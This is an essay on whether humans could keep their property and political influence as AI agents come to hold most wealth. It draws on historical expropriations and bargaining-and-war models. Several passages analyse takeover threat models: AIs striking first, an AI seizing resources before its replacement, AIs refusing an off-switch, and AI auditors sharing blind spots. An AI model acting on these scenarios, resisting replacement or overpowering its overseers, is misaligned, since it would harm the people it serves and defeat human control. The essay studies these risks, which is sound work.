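It is much harder to say how much of that damage the loss of property rights caused, because the Bolsheviks were also fighting a civil war. They had long periods without access to the regions that supplied most of Russia's coal, oil and surplus grain. Foreign governments blockaded their ports, and the railways broke down.

In 1921 the Soviet government stopped seizing peasants' grain and instead took a fixed tax and let them sell the rest. It also allowed private trade and small private businesses. By 1928 the economy had regained most of what it had lost, although the landlords and the owners of large factories had got nothing back. The recovery depended on security for people who were still growing food and running shops, and it happened without compensation for owners who had only collected rent. This is a worrying precedent for retired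 humans, who would also live off what they own.

### The Cherokee and the Tasmanians

The Cherokee lived mainly in Georgia and neighbouring states, on land that treaties with the United States guaranteed to them. By the late 1820s many Cherokee ran modern farms, and the nation had a written constitution and a newspaper. Assadi describes this as a success for President Thomas Jefferson, who had wanted Native Americans to take up intensive farming so that they would need less land and could sell the rest. Assadi admitted to Filan that these sales would have been partly forced.

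Georgia wanted all of the Cherokee land within its borders, especially after prospectors found gold there. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and handed out Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to stop it. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty that gave up all the eastern land for $5 million and territory in the West. Most Cherokee rejected the treaty, but the Senate ratified it by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers began to force out about 16,000 people, and perhaps 4,000 died as a result.

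Assadi argues that the removal was irrational even on selfish grounds, because other tribes learned not to trust the United States and fought harder. He may be right about the country as a whole, but a Georgian who won a farm in the lottery gained immediately, while people elsewhere fought the later wars and paid for them. White Georgians also had little reason to fear that they would be next, because the line between the groups was so clear that taking Cherokee land did little to endanger anyone else's title. This weakens the hope that AIs would protect human property for their own safety.

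Tasmania is Assadi's clearest example of total expropriation. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when British settlers arrived in 1803. After three decades of violence and disease, the colonial government moved the last 200 or so to Flinders Island, where most of them died. It paid nothing for the land. Assadi blames the lack of a shared legal system, an enormous gap in technology, and the absence of any Tasmanian authority that could negotiate. The historian Henry Reynolds disputes the last point. He argues that the survivors did negotiate with the governor's agent in the early 1830s, and left because they believed they could return. If he is right, they had no way to enforce the agreement they made.

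Conquerors often took much less. Assadi told Filan that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility because this made Mexico easier to rule, and that the city of Tlaxcala, which had fought on the Spanish side, kept some of its land. He also told a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the fields into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to collect taxes instead. In all these cases, the conquered people were still useful to their conquerors as officials, allies or taxpayers.

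### The Indian princes

Several hundred princes ruled about two fifths of India under British supervision. After independence in 1947, the new government persuaded or forced them to give up their states. In return, the 1950 constitution guaranteed them tax-free yearly payments, called privy purses. For most princes, these came to a tenth or less of their state's former revenue. They also kept their titles, palaces and other private property.

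In his interview with Filan, Assadi mentioned that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, and he cited Hyderabad. Its ruler refused to join India and the Indian army invaded, but he kept a vast private fortune and received a purse of five million rupees a year.

The payments lasted just over two decades. By 1970 they cost well under 1 per cent of the central government's revenue, so ending them would save little money. But they were an easy target for Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, who was campaigning against privilege. Her first attempt to amend the constitution failed in the upper house by a single vote. She then had the president withdraw recognition from the princes, but the Supreme Court overruled him. After she won a large majority in the 1971 election, parliament amended the constitution to end the payments. Many princes lived on as landowners, hotel owners and elected politicians.

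### What made the difference?

| Owners | What they had lost | How the property went | Time taken | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British aristocrats | Land's central place in the economy, then the Lords' veto | Dilution, then death duties | Over a century | None, but most stayed rich |
| Samurai | Monopoly on fighting and government | Cuts, then forced exchange for bonds | About 10 years | About 40% of former income |
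| Irish landlords | Control over rents and tenants | Mostly voluntary sale | About 40 years | Close to full under the 1903 act |
| Japanese landlords | Influence over the government, after defeat in war | Forced sale | About 4 years | A few per cent, after inflation |
| Taiwanese landlords | Influence, under rulers from the mainland | Forced sale | Less than 5 years | Less than 7 years' rent |
| French and German bondholders | Their bargaining power, once they had lent the money | Inflation | Up to 37 years | About 1% of real value in France; up to 12.5% of face value on German state bonds after 1923 |
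| English monasteries | Religious role and the Pope's protection | Seizure | 4 years | Small pensions for most monks |
| Russian landowners and industrialists | Protection of the old state | Seizure | Less than a year | None |
| Cherokee | Military strength | Disputed treaty and forced removal | About 10 years | $5 million and western land |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Control of the island | War and deportation | About 30 years | None |
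| Indian princes | Power to rule | States merged into India, then pensions cancelled | About 24 years | Pensions for two decades; kept private property |

Comparing similar cases is more informative than counting good and bad outcomes. Irish and Taiwanese landlords both owned farmland that the government wanted tenants to have. Measured in years of rent, the Irish landlords received more than three times as much compensation. They had friends in the British cabinet and the House of Lords, and Britain was rich enough to pay for a peaceful settlement. Taiwan's rulers had recently arrived from mainland China, owned no farmland in Taiwan, and had no obligations to the landlords.

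Japan's lords and samurai belonged to the same warrior class under the same government. The lords could still make trouble when they gave up their domains, and they bargained for a permanent income. By 1876 the ordinary samurai had little left to offer. Patel's advice that people should strike a deal with AIs while they still have something to bargain with fits this case well. The princes' experience suggests that bargaining early may not be enough. They also did so, and got their terms written into a constitution, but a new generation of politicians broke the deal once they had more to gain by breaking it.

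Debt and war contributed to many of the losses. Britain, France and Germany all borrowed heavily to fight, and their bondholders fared worst where the state was least able to raise taxes. Henry VIII and the new Japanese government also needed money. But owners can lose out without a fiscal crisis, as when the Indian government ended the princes' purses even though it could easily afford them.

How easily a government can find and take property also matters. Land can't be moved out of the country, and Henry VIII's officials knew from his survey what every monastery was worth. A stipend or pension is even easier to take, because the government only has to stop paying. British families who moved their wealth into trusts, or gave it to their children early, kept more of it. If people came to depend on a transfer from AI owners or an AI-run government, they would hold the kind of claim that samurai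 and princes lost.

Votes helped former owners less than one might expect. German bondholders could vote, but they were too few or too divided to get their money back. Japanese landlords won a late and partial payment. Voting power may have helped Irish tenants most, because they elected a large bloc of members to the British Parliament. The landlords then benefited from the wish to settle the dispute.

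A shared legal system, Assadi's favoured explanation, predicts whether former owners survived better than it predicts whether they kept their wealth. The Russian revolutionaries destroyed the old legal order before they took the estates, and many former owners died or fled. The Tasmanians had never shared a legal system with the settlers. The Cherokee won in the Supreme Court but could not vote or, in Georgia, testify against white people. Most British peers, samurai, Irish landlords, German savers and Indian princes who lost wealth under their own country's law kept their lives and civil rights. They had time, legal procedures and sometimes pensions, but they lost their property through taxes, forced sales or amendments made under the same legal systems.

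In several cases, taking property from owners who did no work had little visible effect on those who did. After land reform in Japan and Taiwan, farm output grew, and both economies went on to grow extremely fast. Former tenants kept more of what they produced, and factory owners apparently did not expect the government to take their property next. This weakens the argument that taking property from idle owners must frighten everyone else. An orderly process with a clear boundary, such as a limit of a few hectares of rented land, can reassure people whose property falls outside that boundary.

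### How far do the cases apply?

These cases don't show how often owners lose their property, because historians write more about dramatic losses than about uneventful wealth. A study of Florence by Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti found that people with the surnames of the richest families in 1427 still had above-average incomes in 2011, after invasions, new currencies and changes of government. Including Swiss landowners and Oxford colleges would also make owners' record of keeping their property look better. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* points out a related problem in histories of the British aristocracy, which relied heavily on great families who left letters and account books. Fuller probate data changed the date at which the aristocracy's decline seemed to begin.

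The sample is also biased towards the years between 1914 and 1953, when two world wars, a depression and several revolutions hit the owners of Europe and Asia at about the same time. Owners might lose less in a calmer century. But in the dilution scenario, a rentier class would have to survive for a very long time. If owners faced a 0.5 per cent chance of a major seizure each year, they would have a 44 per cent chance of at least one in the 115 years before AI agents caught up in the main example.

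People facing AI agents would differ from all of these groups in ways that could help them. The samurai were a twentieth of Japan's population and the princes a few hundred families, but people with property could include everyone. Much of the pressure against landlords came from tenants who wanted the farms they already worked, whereas AI agents might not resent people or want their houses. People would also start out in control of the courts, the armies and the machines, and none of the declining classes in the table had that control at the end.

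Other differences make the outlook worse. A ruined samurai could become a teacher, and a landlord's grandson could become a banker, but under full automation, people who lost their property would have no wages to fall back on. Declining elites could also join the rising ones. British aristocrats married the daughters of American millionaires, and successful brewers and bankers bought estates and became peers, so within a few generations it was hard to tell old money from new. People could not join the AI agents unless they turned themselves into digital minds, and the boundary between the two groups would stay as clear as the one that kept white Georgians' farms safe.

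In most of these cases, the people who took the property still needed a functioning human society. Even the harshest governments wanted workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and former owners could become any of these. The Tasmanians come closest to having had nothing the stronger side needed except the land they lived on.

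## Does a shrinking share make expropriation more likely?

AI agents have less to gain from taking human property as the human share of wealth shrinks. But people may also become easier to rob, so a smaller share isn't necessarily safer. The risk depends on whether the agents' possible gain falls faster than the difficulty of taking the property.

### What would AI agents gain?

A simple comparison illustrates this, though it isn't a forecast. If AI agents took everything people own, the agents' wealth would grow by h/(1 − h), where h is the human share of wealth. If people took everything the agents own, human wealth would grow by (1 − h)/h.

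| Human share | Agents' gain from taking all human wealth | People's gain from taking all AI-held wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,900% | 1% |
| 90% | 900% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 11% | 900% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,900% |

The agents would also lose some wealth by taking property. People might fight back, businesses might temporarily stop working, and agents might invest less once they no longer trusted property rights. Let k be the total loss as a fraction of AI-held wealth. Taking everything people own is profitable only if h/(1 − h) is greater than k. If k is 5 per cent, it is profitable when people own a tenth of all wealth but not when they own a hundredth.

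In the main example, people spend 4 per cent of their wealth a year and the agents spend nothing, so the agents' possible gain from taking people's wealth, measured as a share of their own, falls by 4 per cent a year. Suppose people own a tenth of all wealth, which makes the gain 11 per cent, and the cost of taking it is 20 per cent. If the cost falls by 2 per cent a year, taking never pays. If it falls by 8 per cent a year, taking starts to pay after about 15 years, when people own about 6 per cent of all wealth. If the cost instead starts at 5 per cent and falls by 2 per cent a year, taking pays at first but stops paying after about 40 years, so people would be safe if they got through those 40 years.

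People might still be able to do a lot of damage. Assadi told Filan that much weaker groups, such as insurgents, have often inflicted serious losses on their opponents, and that people could blow up things the AIs wanted. Filan added that the more valuable the AIs' property is, the more there is to destroy, though AIs might also be much better at protecting it.

If people can destroy only a fixed amount of property, the agents will compare that amount with human wealth in dollars and ignore the human share. Suppose people own $5 trillion and could destroy $10 trillion of AI-held property, so the agents would lose more than they gained by robbing them. If human wealth grows at 6 per cent a year, it will exceed $10 trillion after about 12 years, and robbing people will become profitable even though their share has fallen. But robbing people could also reduce trust, which could lower the value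 of everything the agents own. If it lowered that value by 1 per cent, robbing people would stop being profitable once they owned less than about 1 per cent of all wealth.

That loss would be smaller if the agents stopped using the same courts and stock exchanges as people, which could happen as people became a smaller part of the economy.

A few agents might also gain from a theft that harmed agents as a whole. When people own 1 per cent of all wealth, a group with 1 per cent of AI-held wealth could double its fortune by taking everything people own. Other agents would bear most of the damage to trust. They would have a reason to stop the theft, as the retiree view predicts, but they would have to act in time.

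### Why might a promise not be enough?

War destroys things that both sides want, so both could do better by agreeing in advance on how to divide them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer an agreement to war, but one of them would later have a reason to break it and nobody could stop it.

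War can break out when one side is growing stronger. Suppose people and AI agents divide an income of $100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, leaving $80 a year for the winner. People have a 70 per cent chance of winning now but only 30 per cent from next year on. If they fight now, they can expect $56 a year on average. If they wait, they can get at most $100 this year and $44 a year after that, because the agents could then expect $56 a year from fighting and would have to receive at least that much to keep the peace. Unless people care much less about later years than about this one, they do better by fighting now.

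Both sides would prefer a permanent split to fighting, with $65 going to people and $35 to the agents. The agents can expect only $24 a year from fighting now, so they would promise to accept $35. But people know that the agents could demand $56 next year.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a shift in power can cause war when the shift is large compared with what fighting would destroy. If war destroys a fraction d of everything and both sides are patient, the weakening side has a reason to attack when its chance of winning is about to drop by more than d/(1 − d). In the example, d is 20 per cent, so the drop must exceed 25 percentage points in a single step.

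Dilution alone would rarely shift power that fast. Suppose, as a rough guess, that people's chance of winning a war equals their share of wealth. In the main example, their share never falls by more than about one percentage point a year, so they would have a reason to attack only if a war destroyed less than about 1 per cent of everything. If returns were 100 per cent a year and people still reinvested 60 per cent of them, their share could fall by ten percentage points in a year, and they would have a reason to attack if a war destroyed less than about 9 per cent.

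Military power may change more suddenly than wealth. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies these models to people and AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with people's. He expects AI abilities to grow steadily as developers use more data and computing power, with occasional jumps, and to grow faster if AI systems improve themselves. He considers jumps especially dangerous because the two sides can adjust an agreement to small changes more easily than to large ones.

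People might therefore attack early even if they didn't expect AIs ever to attack them. As Fearon puts it, a declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". For people, that peace might include higher taxes or weaker rights to their property. AIs that foresaw the attack might strike first. An AI could also be the one losing power. If its developer were about to replace it with a better model, it might take what it could first.

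A rising side can sometimes avoid being attacked by giving up part of its new strength. For example, AIs might agree not to improve themselves, or let people keep an off-switch. Goldstein thinks such deals would be unusually difficult because each would change the balance of power. Once the AIs had accepted an off-switch, people could use it to demand further concessions.

A first-strike advantage also makes agreement harder. Fearon compares the situation to two gunmen who would rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In Powell's model, if war destroys a fifth of everything, no peaceful split can last when a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it attacks than if it is attacked. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes wars by itself, but it leaves fewer agreements that both sides would keep.

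The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Suppose people think they have a 60 per cent chance of winning and AIs think they have an 80 per cent chance. If a war would leave $80 of each $100, people expect $48 from fighting and the AIs expect $64. Those amounts add up to $112, so no division of $100 can give both sides what they expect. Goldstein thinks such mistakes are especially likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war of this kind before.

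All these models assume that nobody can enforce agreements between the two sides. If courts and police could still make the strongest AIs obey the law, the agents' promises would be more credible. The models also apply only while people can resist effectively. Goldstein compares much more powerful AIs to humans who step on anthills, since an overwhelmingly stronger side loses very little in a conflict.

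### Could AIs take property lawfully?

People might lose their property without a war. In Powell's simplest model, where both sides know the odds, the weaker side always prefers giving up enough to keep the peace. Suppose AI agents own half of all wealth and would have a 95 per cent chance of winning a war, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of all wealth. On average, the agents would end a war with 76 per cent of present wealth and people with 4 per cent. People would therefore do better to hand over 26 per cent peacefully and keep 24 per cent.

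If the agents already owned 90 per cent of wealth, they would lose by fighting for the rest. People are therefore in most danger when the agents' power grows faster than their wealth, because the agents can then demand more than they own. Powell notes that real governments don't always give in. Britain became less willing to satisfy Hitler in 1939 as it became more certain of what he wanted.

A peaceful transfer could take the form of a tax. In an online debate about AI property rights, one participant worried that AIs might favour very high taxes on land. His flat had room for several hundred racks of computers, so he might not be able to afford the tax on the space. He suggested that AIs could even tax atoms, and the carbon in his body would produce nothing for them. His opponent answered that people who produce nothing could still benefit from economic growth by owning index funds or gold,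 which would rise in value.

The opponent's answer works only if the tax grows no faster than people's investments. Suppose a household has $1 million in a fund and lives on land worth $100,000, taxed at 5 per cent a year. The fund earns 10 per cent a year, and the household spends 4 per cent of the fund each year besides the tax. If the land's value also rises by 10 per cent a year, the tax bill grows faster than the fund, which runs out after about 55 years. The household could sell the land before then, but it would have to rent a home on land that had become just as expensive.

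The first participant thought AIs could simply vote for taxes high enough to drive humans to extinction. His opponent replied, much as Assadi does, that those AIs might be expropriated next. The opponent thought strong property rights would last if nobody could be sure who would be powerful later and if agents either disliked risk or gained enough from investment and trade. The first participant doubted these conditions would hold and asked for a more detailed model.

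A general tax could hurt people without alarming most AIs. If an acre earns $1 million a year as a data centre, its AI owner can easily pay a tax of $500,000. A family that lives on the neighbouring acre owes the same amount but earns nothing from the land. The law treats both owners equally, so a productive AI has little reason to think that its own property will be taken next.

Flat fees would have a similar effect. A household with $400,000 earning 10 per cent makes $40,000 a year. If every investment account cost $50,000 a year to keep open, that household would have to sell assets to pay the fee, while an agent with $1 billion would lose only 0.005 per cent of its wealth. Inflation could also take wealth from people who depended on fixed pensions, as it did from French and German bondholders. At 20 per cent a year, it would halve the value of a fixed payment in less than four years.

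Lawmakers could also redefine what an owner must do to keep property. Many American states take custody of bank accounts and shares after owners have been out of contact for several years, though the owners can claim them back. If a future law set the limit at three years but counted time as experienced by minds that ran 1,000 times as fast as people, the limit would pass in about 26 hours. If the law also ended the right to reclaim the property, people who were out of contact for a weekend could permanently lose their savings.

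Small taxes and fees paid to AI agents would reduce people's returns, like the leak described earlier. People might still get richer each year even as their share of wealth fell faster, and so have little reason to risk a fight.

### How does a small risk add up?

Even if taking human property were rarely worthwhile, it might need to happen only once. On Econlib, Caplan raised this objection to Hanson's hope that humans would live on as retirees among brain emulations. Emulations might experience thousands of years in a single human year. Caplan supposed that each generation of emulations had a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, and concluded that the chance was about 40 per cent per human year.

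His figure implies about 100 generations a year. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of taking human property, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 per cent, in the first year and about 63 per cent within two years. With longer generations, the risk builds more slowly. If emulations run at 1,000 times human speed and a generation lasts 25 years as they experience it, only 40 generations pass each year. The chance is then about 18 per cent in the first year and reaches about 63 per cent after five years.

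Hanson replied that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could give. He had called retirement a "reasonable hope", which he said was quite different from telling people not to worry. Caplan answered that he wasn't asking for guarantees. He wanted to know whether he was wrong to argue that humans would probably be wiped out about a year into Hanson's scenario.

Hanson's reply makes his claim more modest but doesn't refute the calculation. However, the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same and that each generation decides independently. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance that emulations never rob humans and a 50 per cent chance that they are of a more dangerous kind, with a 1 per cent risk in each generation. The average risk in the first generation is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of loss is about 32 per cent after 100 generations and never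 rises above 50 per cent, because half of the cases carry no risk.

In a summary of his criticisms, also on Econlib, Caplan wrote that the risk would probably rise. Within a few of their own generations, emulations could develop a separate identity and have few social ties to humans. He was much less worried about AIs with robot-like minds, which he thought would leave people in charge of business and politics.

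If the yearly risk of expropriation doesn't fall, people will almost certainly lose their property eventually. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year gives a 63 per cent chance of loss within a century and makes loss practically certain within a thousand years. If the risk starts at 1 per cent but halves every 20 years, people have about a 75 per cent chance of never losing their property. This is because the yearly risks add up to only about 0.29 over all future years, and the chance of never losing the property is roughly e^(−0.29).

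The risk must fall fast enough, though. If it drops to half its starting level after 20 years, a third after 40, a quarter after 60, and so on, the chance of loss is about 54 per cent after a thousand years and keeps rising towards certainty.

Dilution could make the risk of expropriation fall fast enough for people to keep their property indefinitely, if the risk depended only on what the agents stood to gain. In the main example, that gain falls by 4 per cent a year. If the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and fell at the same rate, people would have about a 78 per cent chance of never losing their property. But the risk could stay the same or rise if people became easier to rob at least as quickly as the gain fell.

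### Would AIs spare people because it costs so little?

When people own very little, AIs would give up almost nothing by leaving them alone, but Yudkowsky warns in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that this doesn't mean they will. He imagines AIs that surround the Sun with solar collectors. To leave a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth, they would have to give up about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give $77 to any particular stranger, but he won't do so unless he has a reason beyond being rich.

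Yudkowsky also doubts that AIs would be content with less than they could get. A company that built an AI that wanted only one solar panel and a quiet life in the woods would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and he expects training for such problems to produce AIs that keep using every available resource.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is less pessimistic about the same small cost. If AIs seized nearly all power against people's wishes, keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. Even a very slight wish to keep people alive might therefore be enough. That wish could come from the AIs' training, or from a deal with someone else who cared about people. The essay gives about a 70 per cent chance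 that AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

This is a guess, and the essay calls its estimates very speculative. A slight motive to spare people might fail if the AIs were too impatient to accept a short delay, or were competing so fiercely that none could risk slowing down. AIs might also kill many people to gain power in the first place. The essay estimates that about half of all people would die after such a takeover and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. A reader commenting on the online post *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a similar estimate, a chance of about 50 per cent that billions would die, and guesses that killing people would gain AIs between a billionth and a trillionth of their resources.

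The disagreement is partly about what it would mean for an AI to care slightly about people. One critic compared an AI's choice to shopping for fruit. If he valued peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, he would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1 per cent of his money on apples. An AI that slightly liked having people around might likewise prefer another galaxy to keeping them, even if it already owned a billion galaxies. The other side answered that some kinds of caring are more like respect for others' wishes. Few people would kill a planet full of aliens to get a little more land, however useful the land was. Nobody knows which kind of caring AIs would have, if they cared at all.

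Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back if AIs began to destroy their habitat. Resistance could therefore protect people by making their property harder to take, but it could also endanger them by giving AIs a reason to kill anyone who might resist later.

AIs that spared people's lives might still take their property. Redwood Research notes that AIs could destroy the natural environment while keeping people alive in shelters. Keeping people alive might take only a billionth of all wealth. When people own 1 per cent, leaving their property alone costs the AIs about ten million times as much. In the main example, the human share would take another 400 years to fall from 1 per cent to a billionth.

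## Can people keep political influence as their share shrinks?

The law protects people's property only while someone with power upholds it, so people's safety depends partly on how much influence they keep. They influence what the economy produces by spending, and what companies do by voting their shares. They influence the law through elections and, as a last resort, through strikes, revolts and other kinds of force. As the human share, h, falls, people's spending gradually loses influence and control of companies can change hands within a few years, but people's votes in elections need not lose any weight.

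### What spending and shares can do

In the main example, people spend 40 per cent of what they earn, so their spending makes up 40 per cent × h of all income, where h is their share of wealth. That is a fifth of the world's income when people own half of all wealth, but only 0.4 per cent when they own a hundredth, and by then the economy mostly builds machines for AI agents.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this relative disempowerment. People might still be rich, and fast growth might hide their loss of influence. The paper also warns that companies might stop making some things people need because AI customers are more profitable. That danger is easy to overstate, because a company will develop a medicine that costs $1 billion as long as people will pay more than that for it, however small a part of the economy their spending is. In the main example, people's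 total spending grows about 970,000-fold by the time they own a hundredth of all wealth. Companies would have a reason to neglect people mainly where people and AI customers needed the same scarce land, energy or materials.

Shares work differently because most companies give each share one vote, and whoever has more than half the votes can usually elect the whole board. Suppose people and AI agents own shares in the same companies, in proportion to their total wealth, and each group votes together. In the main example, people can elect every board for about 114 years, but two years later they own 49 per cent of the shares and can't elect any. They may still be able to block some decisions. In Britain, for example, changing a company's constitution takes three quarters of the votes cast, so people could prevent such changes until they owned only 25 per cent of the shares, after about 142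 years.

| Human share | Part of all income that people spend | Power over jointly owned companies | Votes in elections, if only people can vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 39.6% | Elect every board | 100% |
| 51% | 20.4% | Elect every board | 100% |
| 49% | 19.6% | Elect no board, but can block constitutional changes | 100% |
| 20% | 8% | Can neither elect boards nor block changes | 100% |
| 1% | 0.4% | Can neither elect boards nor block changes | 100% |

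Agents could gain control much sooner if many people didn't vote their shares. If people voted only 40 per cent of their shares and the agents voted all of theirs, the agents would outvote them once people owned less than about 71 per cent, which would happen after 92 years. People could also keep control for longer, because shares don't all have to carry the same number of votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than a sixth of Meta but has most of the votes, since his shares carry ten votes each. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) notes that a company could also give minority shareholders a veto over certain changes.

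If the agents' wealth is in companies with no human shareholders, people lose control of the economy gradually. They keep running their own companies, but these become a smaller and smaller part of the economy, and people never have a vote in the agents' companies.

### Owners who can't follow their managers

Caplan argued on Econlib that the humans in Hanson's future would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", and that robots would dominate them no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. He compared these humans to General Motors shareholders, who don't assemble the cars, which implies that owners can stay in power without doing the work.

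Shareholders can find it hard to control even human managers. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means classified 44 per cent of the 200 largest American companies as controlled by their managers, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge them. General Motors' board removed its chief executive in 1992, but only after the company had lost billions of dollars and much of its market share. The company went bankrupt in 2009, and its shareholders lost their entire investment even though they had been able to vote throughout.

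Caplan's comparison therefore holds only if owners, besides having a majority of the shares, can tell whether managers are serving them and replace those who aren't. AI managers could be harder to judge and to replace. Kulveit and colleagues, like Millidge, expect AI systems to work too quickly for people to follow. They also expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to companies that don't.

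If supervision lowered people's annual return by 2 percentage points, the agents in the main example would own as much as people after 77 years instead of 115. People would have to choose between keeping control of their companies and keeping their share of wealth.

People could hire other AI systems as auditors, which would be cheaper than human supervision. If each auditor has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a theft, the chance that at least one of three notices it is 94 per cent, provided their mistakes are independent. But if all three are copies of the same model and miss the same things, the chance is still 60 per cent. People would also need to be able to act on what the auditors found.

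If no person could replace a company's AI managers or make them pay out money, the company would already be AI-held wealth. The human share of wealth would have fallen at once, even though people's investment statements had not changed.

### Why would states and companies still serve people?

People could own very little and still decide elections, as long as AI agents couldn't vote. They could then tax AI-held wealth and stop their share from falling. But election results matter only if officials, soldiers and companies obey the winners.

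According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour to function. They suspect that the need for labour matters more, and that its importance is hard to see because it has always been there.

Taxes give even a selfish government a reason to pay for schools. For example, it might spend $10,000 on a child's education and later collect an extra $15,000 in tax on her wages. Under full automation, her education brings in no extra tax, so funding for it depends entirely on the government's goodwill or on voters who can insist on it.

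Governments also need people to enforce their orders. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A government with automated police and soldiers wouldn't face this risk, unless the machines might also refuse. It could also watch people more closely and stop protests before they grew. If AI systems wrote and interpreted the laws as well, citizens might not understand the rules well enough to object to them.

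Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power can influence both the state, which might otherwise protect people from the economy, and public opinion, which might otherwise keep the state in check. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their money to lobby for weaker regulation and to win over the public, as tobacco companies did for decades. The resulting policies can make the companies even richer.

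Attempts to help people can also leave them more vulnerable. If a government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but also gains power over citizens, who once funded it through their taxes and now need its money to eat. In this account, people can lose influence without anyone plotting against them, because companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors and countries adopt it to keep up with rivals.

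Rudolf reaches a similar conclusion by asking why states became kinder after the Industrial Revolution. He gives some credit to liberal ideas and growing wealth, but thinks people underrate the role of competition. A strong industrial state needed skilled workers, customers with money and enough freedom for science to flourish. Feudal lords needed none of these and did well by taking as much as they could from illiterate peasants. Once AI replaces labour, rulers would have little reason to exploit people or to invest in them. People could no longer threaten to strike, or promise that better schools would make the country stronger in ten years.

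Rudolf adds that money would become more powerful. Today it can't reliably buy talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has far outperformed it. Rudolf thinks SpaceX won because of its exceptional people. If the best engineer is an AI that anyone can copy, the richer company can run more copies. The same loss of share would then reduce people's influence more than it does now, because they could no longer make up for a lack of money with talent.

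Democracy is Rudolf's main reason for hope, but he notes that only about 13 per cent of the world's people live in liberal democracies. Those countries might also have to compete with governments that spend nothing on their citizens. If looking after people lowers a country's annual growth by 1 percentage point, a rival whose economy started at the same size will have one 2.7 times as large after a century.

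*How to Count AIs* is more optimistic and says that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People do have these powers under present law, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would still work once governments stopped needing people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like theirs for combining a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for twenty years while companies still needed human workers, people would have time to change the law.

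### Did democracy depend on workers?

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) presents the best-known economic theory of why elites accepted democracy. It argues that elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poor men the vote because they feared revolution. A slightly different explanation is that elites accepted democracy because they needed workers. If that is right, full automation would remove one of democracy's foundations.

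Their model explains why elites didn't just pay the poor to stay calm. Suppose a revolution would gain each poor person $3,000 a year permanently, after allowing for the damage it caused, and the elite can afford to pay each of them $4,000 a year. If the poor can threaten to revolt every year, the elite has to keep paying, so the poor accept the money. But if they are organised enough to revolt in only one year out of ten, they can expect $4,000 now and an average of only $400 a year later. They will revolt unless the elite can commit itself to sharing its wealth in later years. Giving the poor the vote does this, because a poor majority can then set taxes every year.

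A constant threat can therefore produce welfare payments without democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state so early. Britain's Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. Income inequality in England and Wales also fell after 1871, though workers' growing skills were partly responsible.

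The model assumes that elites can't take the vote back. If they could abolish elections once the threat of revolt had passed, the vote would be no more reliable than any other promise. On this theory, automated armies would therefore threaten people's political influence more than automated factories would.

Ben Garfinkel's 2021 essay *Is democracy a fad* draws on the two economists' later work to explain why industrialization made elites less hostile to democracy. Voters can easily divide a landlord's estate among his tenants, but dividing a car factory would ruin it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gain from tax-funded schools. Meanwhile, crowded cities, mass armies and long supply chains made angry workers more dangerous.

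Garfinkel expects automation to reverse much of this. Strikes and refusals to serve in the army would achieve nothing, and machines could put down protests. Elites would gain nothing from public schools and would have more to fear from voters, many of whom would live on welfare and see that the rich had done nothing to earn their income. He points out that nearly all states were dictatorships until about two centuries ago, and says he would bet against democracy in the long run. One reader replied that he hadn't shown how often two-century trends reverse.

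Historical data support a link between industrial workers and democracy. *Industrialization and Democracy* (2021), a preprint, examined manufacturing employment in 145 countries from 1845 to 2015. It found that all the highly developed countries of the West and East Asia became democratic when about a quarter of their workers were in manufacturing. Almost no other country has reached that level without eventually becoming a democracy. *Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) examined opposition movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006. It found that movements dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than others, while the evidence for middle-class movements was mixed.

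*Workers of the World, Unite!* directly tests whether fear of revolution led European countries to extend the vote, by checking whether they did so after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries between 1820 and 1938. They often did, but news of a revolution can spread democratic ideas as well as fear, so the result doesn't prove that fear was the cause.

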